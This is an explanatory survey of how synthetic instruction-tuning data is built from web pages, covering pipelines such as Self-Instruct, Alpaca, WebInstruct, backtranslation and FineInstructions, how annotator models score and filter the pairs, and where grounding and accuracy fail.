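# Synthetic instruction data made from web text: how it is built, how far it scales and what goes wrong

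## What synthetic instruction data from the web is

Synthetic instruction data from the web is training material for language models that a language model has written from web pages. Each example pairs a request, such as a question about potatoes or an instruction to summarise a court ruling, with an answer that draws on a web page. Developers first used such data to turn a raw language model into one that answers its users, which takes comparatively few examples. Researchers have since built much larger collections. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) produced over a billion examples and trained models from scratch on them alone.

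### Why instruction data has been scarce

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word but sometimes part of one or just a comma. Each model has a fixed list of tokens. The list for Instella-MoE, an open model described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), has 128,896 entries.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token a little more probable. In the notation of the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to find the parameters Θ that maximize the sum of log P(uᵢ |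 uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ). Here uᵢ is the token to predict and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see. The text doesn't need to be labeled, because the next token is already the right answer.

Pretraining can therefore use any text, and the web has a great deal of it. A web corpus is a large collection of text from crawled pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, holds billions of pages, and FineWeb and DCLM are filtered sets that other groups have made from it. Developers pretrain on trillions of tokens because models have kept improving with more text and longer training. Patel and colleagues note that a model also acquires the vast majority of its knowledge during pretraining.

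A pretrained model learns to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave written tasks to the original GPT-3, which mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and often failed to stop.

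Instruction tuning addresses this with a later stage of supervised training on pairs of a request (the prompt) and an answer (the response). Developers calculate the loss nearly as in pretraining, but commonly count only the response tokens. The model thus learns P(response | prompt) and isn't trained to predict the prompt itself.

At first, people wrote the correct answers needed at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, and their supervised training set had about 13,000 prompts. The work is slow because annotators need creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, as Wang and colleagues explain. But a small amount of human data had a large effect. After further training on the contractors' rankings of different outputs, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that human raters preferred to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

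Instruction tuning still uses far less text than pretraining. Liu and colleagues pretrained Instella-MoE on 7.1 trillion tokens and tuned it on about 2.9 million examples. They dropped every example longer than 32,768 tokens, so the tuning set held at most about 95 billion tokens, a little over one percent of the pretraining text. The two stages have also become less distinct, since their pretraining mixture already included a collection of instruction-style examples.

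### What one record contains

The record below, including the web page, is invented. It contains a passage from that page, a pair made from the passage, and four other entries.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Web passage | "Main-crop potatoes are nearly ready when the leaves turn yellow. Cut the stems to ground level, then wait two weeks before lifting so that the skins can set. Let the potatoes dry for a few hours and store them in paper sacks. Keep the sacks in the dark, as light turns potatoes green." |
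| Prompt | The leaves on my main-crop potatoes have just gone yellow. Should I dig them up now? |
| Response | Not yet. Cut the stems down to ground level and leave the potatoes in the soil for another two weeks, so that their skins can set. After lifting them, let them dry for a few hours and keep them in paper sacks in the dark. |
| Quality score | 4 out of 5 |
| Reference answer | No. Cut the stems and wait two weeks. |
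| Topic | Gardening: vegetables |
| Source address | allotment-society.example/potatoes |

The source document is the web page the passage came from. A generator model wrote the prompt and the response. An annotator model, which labels, scores or filters prompt-response pairs, added the quality score, the reference answer and the topic. The same model can do both jobs. The program that fetched the page recorded the source address, so no model is needed for that field. The student model is later trained on the record.

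An auxiliary annotation is anything attached to the prompt and response. Other common annotations are the rubric, a list of points for marking an answer, and the reasoning trace, the steps that lead to the answer. A quality score depends on its scale. On the scale that Patel and colleagues use, an answer gets a 5 only if it contains nothing extraneous. The response in the potato record gets a 4 because its storage advice goes beyond the question. The reference answer, unlike the response, is there so that a program or a judging model can mark other answers against it. Liu and colleagues had a judge model compare their student model's answers with reference answers, then chose further training examples based on the errors it found.

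The potato prompt makes sense to someone who has never seen the page, but many pairs made from web text do not. Patel and colleagues give the example "What club does Helen like?", which is useless without the document about Helen. Datasets with such questions usually place the document before the question, so the student practises reading comprehension instead of answering users who provide only a question.

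Grounding is the requirement that the source document support the response. A sentence in the passage supports each statement in the potato response. If the generator had added that green potatoes contain a poison called solanine, the addition would be true but not grounded, because the passage doesn't mention it and the generator would be relying on its memory alone. If the allotment society had printed "two days" by mistake, a response that repeated the advice would be wrong even though it was fully grounded. To let a program measure grounding, Patel and colleagues require at least 80 percent of each answer to be text copied from the document.

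Rephrasing means using a model to rewrite a document in another form while keeping its information, such as by turning a page into questions and answers. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) also rewrite pages as tables, tutorials and mathematical word problems in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The two can overlap, because a page rephrased by a strong model contains the page's facts in that model's wording, and perhaps some of the model's own knowledge as well.

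### From hand-written tasks to web documents

The first way to deal with the shortage of human writers was to have a model invent the tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand as a starting pool. In each round, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and showed them to GPT-3 as examples. GPT-3 wrote new instructions, then inputs and outputs for them. The program added a new instruction to the pool only if its wording did not overlap too much with any instruction already there. The result was 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, many of them faulty.

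GPT-3 then trained on this material, which it had written itself. On unfamiliar tasks, its score for overlap with the expected answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, while an InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8. The untuned model could hardly follow instructions, so much of the gain probably came from learning what kind of output an instruction calls for.

A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford made the method cheap and turned it into distillation. *Alpaca* started from the same 175 tasks but used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 pairs for less than $500. The student was a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, and tuning it cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The test was small and the developers were the judges, but it showed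 that a passable imitation could be made for less than $600.

Alpaca's answers were short, like those of its generator, and often contained made-up information. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it answered Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. One answer is not enough to tell whether the error came from the tuning data or the underlying LLaMA model. Either way, the method could not have caught such an error, because no pair came with a document to check it against.

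The other worry was variety, since all of the pairs went back to 175 seeds and to whatever the generator tended to produce from them. *BeyondWeb*, from the data company DatologyAI (2025), lists limited diversity, gaps in coverage and invented content among the weaknesses of data that a model writes from its own knowledge. Wang and colleagues had started from the complaint that human-written tasks also lack diversity, because people mostly write tasks of a few popular types.

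Web pages can supply both subjects and facts for instruction data. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) assumed that a large body of human writing contains passages that would make excellent responses to some instruction. They trained a model to estimate P(prompt | response), the reverse of the usual direction, and used it to write an instruction for each of some 502,000 passages from a web crawl. A model then rated the pairs on a five-point scale so that the researchers could keep the best. The responses are human prose about whatever people publish on the web. Each comes from an existing page, and its facts are only as reliable as that page.

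### Found, document-based and memory-based pairs

People use the term "web instruction data" for datasets that differ in who wrote the instruction-response pairs and where the facts in the responses come from.

Found pairs are questions and answers that already exist on the web, on quiz sites, in exam collections and in question-and-answer forums. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) searched a crawl for them and used models to extract them. The resulting dataset has ten million pairs, while most earlier instruction sets in their survey had fewer than a million. Found pairs are sparse, however. Even after they had narrowed the crawl to 18 million documents, mainly from sites that looked promising, only about 30 percent of the documents contained a usable question with its answer.

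Document-based pairs do not have this limit, because the page does not have to contain a question. A generator reads an ordinary page and writes the prompt, the response or both. Examples include the backtranslated pairs of Li and colleagues, the potato record, and the question-and-answer rewriting in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). That study treats rewriting web pages and writing textbook-style material as separate methods. *BeyondWeb* makes a similar distinction between "source rephrasing" and a "generator-driven" approach.

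For memory-based, or generator-driven, pairs, a model writes both the prompt and the response from information stored in its parameters, perhaps with some example tasks as a guide. The Self-Instruct and Alpaca datasets are examples.

Actual datasets do not fit neatly into these categories. Yue and colleagues describe their set as "purely mined from the Web", but where an answer lacked an explanation, they had two models try to fill in the missing reasoning. The models wrote those steps, even though the question and final answer came from a web page. Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, can look document-based because its prompts included material from the web. But *BeyondWeb* counts it as generator-driven, because that material mainly set the subject and the model supplied the content.

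### The kinds of evidence

The supply of document-based pairs is large, because Patel and colleagues kept about three per page on average and crawls hold billions of pages. It is harder to establish whether training on them helps, and the evidence comes from several kinds of work on different questions.

Researchers can use theory to work out what would happen to supply and quality under certain assumptions, such as whether repeated training on model-written text would lead to model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety. Controlled training experiments can show whether a particular ingredient made the student model better, because researchers change only that ingredient. For example, Niklaus and colleagues trained models of the same 1.2-billion-parameter design on about 21 billion tokens each, varying the rewriting instructions, the generator or the source pages.

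Inspections of finished datasets measure how many pairs are wrong or repeat one another. Contamination audits check whether test questions or their answers, exact or reworded, have got into the training data. This benchmark contamination can make a student model's scores meaningless. Experiments on annotator bias test whether a model that scores or labels pairs passes its biases on to the student. Developers' reports can show whether full-size models trained partly on such data perform well, but they seldom show how much the data contributed, because those models usually differ from their rivals in many other respects.

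## How web documents are turned into prompt-response pairs

How much a web page has to change to become a training pair depends on what it already contains. A quiz site has both questions and answers. A repair guide has something close to an answer, but not the request that goes with it. A mailing-list thread usually has neither in usable form, so a model has to write both. Developers have built datasets from all three kinds of page, and their papers describe the process in enough detail to show which words in a finished pair came from a person and which from a model.

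### Finding pairs that already exist

The ten million pairs in WebInstruct, the dataset used to train the MAmmoTH2 models, began as questions and answers on websites. Finding them was the hard part, because exam problems make up a tiny part of Common Crawl and having a large model read every page would cost far too much. Yue and colleagues therefore started with fastText, a small, fast program that classifies a text by its words and short runs of words. They trained it with 100,000 exam problems from educational websites as positive examples and 100,000 random Common Crawl documents as negative examples.

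| Step | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First search | fastText classifier | 100 billion tokens of text |
| First choice of websites | GPT-3.5 | about 50,000 of some 600,000 sites |
| Second search | retrained fastText classifier | 40 billion tokens of text |
| Second choice of websites | GPT-4 | 18 million documents |
| Extraction | Qwen-72B | about 5 million pairs, from 30 percent of the documents |
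| Refinement | Qwen-72B and Mixtral 8×22B | 10 million pairs |

Yue and colleagues used the first search only to find good websites. They grouped its results by site and used GPT-3.5 to pick the sites that might hold instruction data. Pages from the chosen sites became the positive examples for a better classifier, and pages from the rejected sites were added to the negative examples. Judging whole sites takes little compute, because one GPT-3.5 decision replaces thousands.

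No GPT model wrote any of the dataset's text, so Yue and colleagues' description of it as free of GPT-4 distillation is true of the wording. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 selected which websites could contribute, so any kind of instructive website they failed to identify would be missing from the dataset.

Rules first stripped out advertisements, menus and leftover page code. Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, then copied out any questions with their answers, or returned nothing if the page had none. The paper's introduction instead credits this step to Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Thirty percent of the 18 million pages is 5.4 million, so pages that contained any pairs gave about one each on average.

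Yue and colleagues used two models in the cleaning step for variety and merged the results. Oddly, this step doubled the size of the dataset, probably because both models rewrote the same candidates. If so, the ten million pairs contain only about five million different questions, most of them in two versions.

The explanations that refinement adds are not always real derivations. One extracted question asks for the distance from the point (3/2, 3/2) to a line, and the website gives only the result, 61√(2/905). The refined answer states the general formula, d = |Ax₀ + By₀ + C| / √(A² + B²), substitutes the numbers, and then goes straight to the website's result. That result is correct, since it and the substituted formula both come to about 2.87. But the model skipped the arithmetic that would have exposed a mistake, so if the website's answer had been wrong, refinement could easily have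 attached a plausible derivation to it.

The models go further in another pair. The extracted question asks for the two main ways of classifying minerals, and the extracted answer lists four properties: luster, streak, breakage and hardness. The refined answer divides the criteria into physical and chemical properties and adds crystal form, density and chemical composition. Yue and colleagues present this as a success, and the refined answer is better, but it comes mostly from the models' memory, because the extracted text has nothing about chemical composition. They acknowledge that refinement sometimes changes the original meaning and introduces invented content. Refinement also cannot fix a pair when extraction has destroyed the formatting of a formula.

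The search started from exam problems, so most of the pairs, about 87 percent, are exam-style questions. The rest come from forum discussions. Yue and colleagues concede that the humanities and everyday conversation may be underrepresented. Different seed pages would help, but only where people have already posted questions with their answers.

### Writing the missing prompt

Far more pages contain an explanation without a matching question. Li and colleagues used such text as responses. They split pages from ClueWeb, a collection of popular web pages, at their headings and took the text under each heading as a candidate response. They removed duplicates and passages of unsuitable length, and used rules of thumb, such as the share of capital letters in the heading, to discard text that was probably of poor quality.

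"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" started with 3,200 highly rated prompt-response pairs that people had written for Open Assistant, an open collection of conversations. It used these pairs to tune two copies of the LLaMA model, one to write responses to prompts and the other, called the backward model, to write prompts for responses. The backward model then wrote a prompt for each passage of web text, and the other copy rated the resulting pairs.

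The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers take good sentences in the target language and have a model produce matching source sentences. Any clumsy machine output is then on the input side, and the system still learns to produce human sentences. In Li and colleagues' method, the backward model's text is also on the input side, and only the response tokens count in the loss, so the student model is never trained to produce that text.

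The backward model's share of the text is also small. Across all 502,133 candidate pairs, the prompts average 352 characters and the responses 1,722. In the 41,821 pairs that passed the strictest quality filter, the averages are 115 and 1,663, so the human-written responses make up about 94 percent of the text.

Some web passages make poor responses, and a model can't always work out a suitable prompt for a passage. A passage comes from a longer page, and its author may have assumed that readers had seen the section above. Many requests can also fit the same passage. For the potato passage in the previous section, "How do I store potatoes?" is a reasonable guess, but half of the passage is about when to dig them up. A student model trained on many such pairs would learn to stray from the question. Li and colleagues got poor results when they trained on the pairs without first selecting the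 good ones.

The web pairs and the Open Assistant pairs differed in style, so each pair was labelled with an extra sentence during training. Web pairs carried "Answer with knowledge from web search", and Open Assistant pairs carried "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant". The student model could then learn both styles without confusing them.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, kept the backward model but did not use the passages unchanged. They switched from ClueWeb to Dolma because ClueWeb requires paid access and cutting its pages into presentable responses takes carefully designed rules. Dolma is open, and its Common Crawl portion is already plain text. They took the portion that a language model could predict best, which tends to be cleaner prose, and dropped documents that nearly filled the model's input window, about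 a quarter of the total.

Plain text from a crawl often rambles and has lost its paragraph breaks. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had Llama-2-70B-chat, a model already tuned for conversation, rewrite each page as a better response to its new prompt. A version with a tenth of the parameters produced worse responses.

This fixes the style but loses the main attraction of the earlier method, that people had written the responses. The rewriting model might also ignore the page and answer from memory. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat answer the same prompts without the pages, then compared the texts using MAUVE, which measures how alike two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. Two separate batches of 10,000 direct answers scored 0.960 against each other. The rewritten responses scored 0.340 against the direct answers, and the original web passages scored 0.034.

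The rewritten text is thus much closer to the model's usual output than the web pages are, but still clearly different from it, so the pages did influence the result. MAUVE compares the general character of texts, so it cannot separate facts from phrasing. A response could take its distinctive wording from the page and still contain claims that appear nowhere on it.

### Writing both halves

When a model writes the responses, there is little reason to use only pages that read like responses. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write several prompt-response pairs about any given text.

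Cheng and colleagues took their training material from dozens of existing datasets in which each passage already had questions and answers, or other tasks, attached to it. The passages include encyclopedia articles, stories, news, social media posts and academic tests. They tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to take a passage as input and produce all of its prompt-response pairs as output. This took two days on four graphics processors.

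Each training sequence contained several passages from the same dataset with their pairs, so the generator learned to continue in whatever format it had just seen. Cheng and colleagues used this on web text. In the second round, they placed a finished passage and its pairs before each new passage, and the generator wrote similar tasks for the new one. The student then reads a few related examples in a row, as it might in a prompt that demonstrates a task before posing it.

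Converting 40 million web texts produced about five pairs per text, or 200 million in total, each roughly 52 tokens long. The texts are a fifth of a 100-billion-token sample, so they should contain around 20 billion tokens. The generator takes about a day to process a billion tokens of web text on a single A100, a common data-center processor. At that rate, one A100 could do the whole job in about three weeks, which is very little computing time for 200 million examples.

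Using an inexpensive generator lowers the quality of the responses. On new passages from datasets it had trained on, its responses scored 70.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 55.2 on datasets it had never seen. Web pages are more like the unseen datasets. When GPT-4 checked a sample of the finished web data, it marked 77.5 percent of the responses as accurate. Many of the pairs are reading-comprehension questions that can't be answered without the passage, so Cheng and colleagues train on each passage together with its pairs.

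People who use a chatbot rarely ask questions like those in reading tests. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) describes SynthQuestions, a dataset whose developers started with real user questions and tried to reconstruct why people asked them. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters picked out the key concepts in each question. The developers searched Google for those concepts and kept the top result as the source document. The model then invented a situation in which a particular user, reading that document, would have a reason to ask the question.

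With these reconstructions as a guide, a generator can start from a new web page, invent a reader for it, and then write that reader's question. The potato record shows why inventing a reader first might help. A generator that has only the passage would tend to write "When are main-crop potatoes ready?" If it first invents a reader who is looking at yellow leaves, it can write "Should I dig them up now?" The reader and the motive are fictional, and the top search result may not be a page that the original questioner ever saw.

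*Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) presents WebR, which uses an ordinary instruction-tuned model for every step, without specially trained generators, and doesn't need tidy pages. It creates pairs in one of two ways. In "Web as Instruction", the prompt combines the raw page with a model-written request to rework it, and the response is the reworked text. For example, the prompt might contain the whole potato page followed by a request for a checklist. In "Web as Response", the model infers which instruction the page could answer, as in backtranslation, then drafts its own response and refines it.

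In the first branch, the prompt contains everything the student model needs, so the pair trains it to edit text without having to recall facts. In the second, the prompt leaves out the web page, so the student has to supply the facts itself. The accuracy of the response therefore matters much more in this branch, where the generator starts from its own draft.

The most extreme datasets keep almost nothing of the source page. For *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, the developers took topics from the Romanian web, some of them from readable titles in web addresses. A model expanded each topic in two stages, then wrote several kinds of request and answer about it. The developers wanted subjects that Romanians write about, as an alternative to translating English instruction data, and state that they were not trying to produce verified knowledge from the source pages.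 The resulting data is memory-based, like Cosmopedia.

Licences can also narrow the choice of pages. *Mimir* (2026), a small model for Danish and English, was built only from sources its developers had permission to use. Converting openly licensed text produced about 4 billion tokens of instruction data per pass through the training set. The rest had to come from elsewhere, including existing instruction sets whose faulty answers were repaired by a model.

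### FineInstructions, step by step

Patel and colleagues took prompts from people and responses from web pages, and used models mainly to join the two. Their paper illustrates this with a message from a mailing list for insulin pump users. In it, one member quotes a reply, full of typing errors, about the damage diabetes does to teeth. The member already knows this and explains that they are too busy to floss after every meal, and the text is followed by an advertisement for Yahoo! Auctions.

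**Making the templates.** Patel and colleagues first gathered about 21.5 million queries from 20 collections, including forum questions, searches and chatbot logs. They removed harmful queries and ones that overlapped with common tests. They then used a large model, Llama-3.3 70B, to turn some 50,000 queries into templates by replacing specific details with a description of what belongs there. One template is "what effects does *a medical or psychological condition* have?", where the italics mark the slot to be filled.

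For each template, the large model also wrote a short description of the kind of document that could fill the slots and answer the question. Patel and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on these examples and used it to process the remaining millions. The resulting bank has about 18 million templates.

Trying all 18 million templates on every page would be impractical, so a search program uses embeddings to find the nearest templates quickly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an embedding model produces similar lists for texts with related meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

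Ordinary embeddings capture whether two texts are about the same thing, but Patel and colleagues needed a stricter test of whether the page contains an answer to the question. They had the large model judge whether pages and their nearest templates were compatible, then retrained the embedding model to move good matches closer together and bad ones apart. They did this twice.

A single embedding for a long page blurs its subjects together. A page that spends one paragraph on gum disease and ten on insulin pumps would match only templates about pumps. The retrained model therefore produces six embeddings per page. One is the plain average over all tokens, and the other five each concentrate on a different part. If the page has T tokens with embeddings h₁ to h_T, the embedding for part k is a weighted average of them, in which token t has a weight proportional to

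exp(−½ ((t − c_k) / 0.05T)²), with the center c_k = kT/6.

On a page of 1,200 tokens, the five centers are at tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. A token 60 places from a center has about 61 percent of the center token's weight, and a token 200 places away, at the next center, has less than half a percent. Each embedding therefore describes almost entirely the text around its own center.

The position of the part of a page that retrieved a template correlated at 0.99 with the position of the answer. Most answers come from between 19 and 71 percent of the way through the page. Little comes from the very top or bottom, where menus and footers tend to be, although the flossing message has its useful sentence in the opening lines.

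A template becomes a candidate if its cosine similarity with the page is above 0.865. Patel and colleagues chose this threshold by hand and say that a more systematic choice might give better results. They then draw six candidates at random, weighting the draw to match the mix of simple and complex requests in real chatbot conversations, because short templates with one slot fit far more pages than long ones with ten.

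**Filling the slots and answering.** One of the templates matched to the flossing message asks about the effects of a condition. A model with 3 billion parameters fills the slot to produce "what effects does diabetes have?" and selects the part of the page that answers it. The answer begins "Diabetes has several effects, including being" and continues with the quoted reply about periodontal disease, dry mouth, decay and lost teeth. The model wrote six of the answer's 30 words, so 80 percent of the text is copied, which is exactly the limit.

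The small model was trained for this job in two rounds, first on about 100,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter model. It then generated many pairs itself, and Patel and colleagues kept about 100,000 good ones for the second round. About 5 percent of these examples have an empty correct output, which trains the model to output nothing when the template does not fit the page.

A language model normally generates text one token at a time, so a long answer takes more compute than a short one, even if all of it is already on the page. Patel and colleagues avoid most of this compute by having the model mark where an excerpt starts and ends. The model writes an opening tag, the excerpt's first few words, a placeholder for the middle, the last few words and a closing tag. An ordinary program then finds the excerpt on the page and fills in the middle. A 300-word excerpt therefore takes about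 as much compute to produce as a 30-word one.

The copying is not always exact. The word "accompanied" is misspelled as "accompied" in the message and as "accompined" in the answer, so the model presumably generated that word itself.

A grounded answer can also fit its question badly. Every claim in the flossing answer comes from the page, but someone who asks what effects diabetes has would expect to hear about eyes, kidneys and nerves. The page supports a good answer to a question about diabetes and teeth, but the template had no slot for teeth, so the question was much broader than the material. Nothing in the pair indicates that the claims come from one list member's email.

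In another printed example, the answer to a question about connecting a database comes from a programming tutorial and keeps its chatty voice, including the misspelled "let's install the required dependancies". In a third, a template with many slots turned an article about medical notes into a request for help with a medical note that is "healthcare-related". Patel and colleagues say complex templates are a common source of failure, and suggest that larger models might fill them better.

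Matching templates to web documents changes the mix of requests. When Patel and colleagues ran the process on a large web corpus, it produced about 1.08 billion pairs from 4.3 million of the 18 million templates. About half of the pairs came from the templates of GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions that supplied only about 14 percent of the original queries. StackExchange, a network of largely technical forums, supplied about half of the queries but at most 1 percent of the pairs. A short search question fits thousands of pages, while a forum question about a particular error message fits almost none. So although the individual requests are realistic, their proportions reflect what web pages can answer more than what people ask.

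### Who writes what, and at what cost

| Method | Who writes the prompt | Who writes the response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct (Yue and colleagues) | People; models reword it | People; models add explanations | Refinement changes the meaning or adds facts from memory |
| Backtranslation (Li and colleagues) | A model | People | The prompt does not fit, or the passage makes a poor answer |
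| Back-and-forth translation (Nguyen and colleagues) | A model | A model, from a page | The model's own knowledge mixes with the page's |
| Instruction Pre-Training (Cheng and colleagues) | A model | A model, from a page | Inaccurate answers; questions that need the passage |
| FineInstructions (Patel and colleagues) | People; a model fills the slots | People, for at least 80 percent of the text | Questions too broad for the page; the page's own errors and tone |
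| Topic seeding (*Neurograf v1*) | A model | A model | No source text to check the facts against |

The more of a response people wrote, the more it has the usual faults of web pages, such as typos, missing context and a tone meant for someone else. Models are very good at fixing these faults, but their rewriting makes the result harder to check. A program can confirm that a copied sentence is on the page by searching for it, but checking a rewritten sentence requires another model to judge whether the meaning has changed, and that model can be wrong.

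Copying also suits some subjects better than others. For a question about storing potatoes, a good page may contain the whole answer in plain words. A bare exam result has no explanation to copy, so a person or a model has to write one. This is probably why Yue and colleagues, who wanted to improve reasoning, accepted so much model-written text, while Patel and colleagues, who wanted students to absorb knowledge from the web, allowed so little.

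The methods differ in how much computation they need, mainly because they use models of different sizes to process most of the pages. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 24 times as much as a 3-billion-parameter one. Yue and colleagues used large models to process 18 million documents. Patel and colleagues used a large model to prepare examples, then trained small models on them to do most of the writing, and the copying tags reduced the computation further. Cheng and colleagues used 7 billion parameters throughout. These savings make it feasible to convert a whole crawl, but they leave most of the work to the least capable models.

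The alternative is to keep an expensive model and run it on fewer pages. *Not All Documents Are What You Need for Extracting Instruction Tuning Data* argues that extracting every pair from a web corpus is too costly, and that training on all of them can make the student model worse. The system it introduces, EQUAL, groups the documents into clusters, then alternates between choosing documents and extracting pairs from them. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, chose their websites before extraction began.

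## How models annotate and filter the pairs

Many converted pairs are faulty, so developers have annotator models label the material and use the labels to decide what to keep. Labelling whole pages before conversion avoids converting useless ones, and labelling finished pairs can catch mistakes the generator added.

### Quality scores

A widely used score rates a page's educational value from 0 to 5. FineWeb's developers used it to select FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of instructive pages. As *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, a large model scores a sample of pages, and a small classifier learns to predict those scores. The developers then run the classifier on the whole corpus and keep the pages above a threshold.

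Idahl and colleagues object that a single score mixes several qualities. A legal analysis may be carefully reasoned but score low because it isn't laid out as a lesson. A page that teaches well may also be out of date or full of marketing. The filter also favors history and science over entertainment, business and travel. This bias carries over into instruction data, because a generator can't write questions from pages the filter has removed.

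Their own annotators give each document 18 labels, including writing quality, depth of reasoning, commercial bias, how quickly the content will become outdated, and whether it contains personal information. A developer can select pages with deep reasoning, little marketing and no personal data. The pipeline in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* still reduces quality to one scale, but combines several classifiers and sorts pages into 20 buckets before a model generates anything from them.

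Models score finished pairs by how well the response answers the prompt. Li and colleagues had a model rate pairs on a five-point scale, and their strictest filter kept about 8 percent of them. The rater and the model trained on the pairs were both LLaMA models, so the method didn't need a stronger model. But if a model is bad at telling good answers from poor ones, its ratings will be unreliable.

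Patel and colleagues scored the pairs with Flow Judge, a ready-made judge model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its five-point scale runs from irrelevant answers to ones with nothing extraneous, vague or repetitive. They kept pairs that scored 4 or more, which in practice also removed badly filled templates and answers that the document did not support. The scale does not rate truth separately, so a clear, concise answer that repeats a page's mistake could still get a 5.

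### Topic and difficulty labels

Developers use topic labels to control the mix of subjects. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) describes how the open Marin project sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, for 200 buckets in total. The team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures of these buckets, then fitted a regression to the results to guide how often to sample from each one. This means the team can keep low-scoring documents in the corpus but sample them less often. Held considers some of them useful because much of the input models receive in use is messy.

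Patel and colleagues needed topic labels for more than a billion pairs, so they had Llama-3.3 70B label the templates instead, which cut the number of labels by a factor of about 250. This works when the template indicates the topic, as with one about the effects of a medical condition, but a template like "Give me a summary of *topic*" could be about anything. In these categories, which can overlap, science accounts for 37 percent of the pairs and medicine for 10 percent, but mathematics for only 0.58 percent and code for 0.25 percent. The mathematics share is still more than six million pairs, enough to build a specialized training set.

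Difficulty is harder to label, because a question that looks simple may take many steps to solve. *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the length of Llama-3.3 70B's answers to a sample of questions as a rough measure. The median answer was 434 words for the paper's own dataset and 354 for the next highest dataset in the comparison. Hard problems tend to need longer answers, but so do vague questions and questions that ask for several things at once.

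### Reference answers in Webscale-RL

Reference answers are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where the student model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Webscale-RL*, use a reward R of 1 if the student's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to maximize the average reward,

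E[R(q, a)], where q is a question from the dataset and a is an answer drawn from P_θ(a | q).

The dataset therefore needs only questions and short, checkable answers, because the student supplies the reasoning.

Cen and colleagues started with about a million documents from sources including DCLM, Wikipedia and collections of mathematics and code. They removed the obviously poor ones with simple rules, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to remove pages that were mostly menus and footers, and fragments with too little context to verify an answer.

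GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, gave each remaining document a domain label such as healthcare or commerce. Cen and colleagues had prepared a separate set of example questions for each domain, and the label determined which set the generator saw. Each document also got up to three personas, imagined readers who might be interested in it. For a healthcare page, these could be a medical expert, a patient and a health journalist.

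GPT-4.1 then wrote questions from each persona's point of view. The student would not be given the page, so the instructions required each question to include any necessary context. The answer had to be short, such as a number, date, name or phrase.

Finally, GPT-4.1-mini checked whether the source document supported each answer and whether the question gave the answer away. One question that did was "If potato skins need two weeks to set after I cut the stems, how long should I wait before lifting?" A student model could earn the reward by copying "two weeks" from the question. After removing pairs that overlapped with evaluation tests, Cen and colleagues had about 1.2 million left.

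The answers come from the documents, so GPT-4.1 did not have to solve the problems. Cen and colleagues argue that this makes the data less dependent on a strong teacher model. But the correctness check only confirms that the document supports the answer. If the document is wrong, the student is rewarded for repeating the error. The checker is also a smaller model from the same family as the generator, so it may well miss some of the same errors.

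Cen and colleagues expect the method to scale easily to the size of a pretraining corpus. There are enough documents, but GPT-4.1 has to process every page that passes the simple rules, so a billion documents would cost about a thousand times as much as a million.

### Reference answers in NaturalReasoning

Yuan and colleagues wanted questions that require longer reasoning, so they selected pages more strictly. A model rated documents from DCLM and FineMath, a corpus of mathematical web text, on four scales: the completeness of the problem, its complexity and technical depth, its correctness, and the amount of reasoning on the page. They kept documents that showed a high degree of reasoning, such as those with full marks for both complexity and reasoning.

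Llama-3.3 70B then wrote a new, self-contained question from each document. It also checked whether a correct answer could be derived from the document and, if so, recorded it as the reference answer. After removing near-duplicates, Yuan and colleagues had 2.8 million questions, about 82 percent of which had a reference answer.

| Length of reference answer | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| One word | 10.7% |
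| 2 to 9 words | 20.0% |
| 10 words or more | 50.9% |
| No reference answer | 18.3% |

Only about 31 percent of the questions have the kind of short answer that Cen and colleagues require. The long reference answers are typically summaries of the relevant part of the page, or useful clues. Grading a response against a long reference answer requires a judge model, because two correct explanations may share few words.

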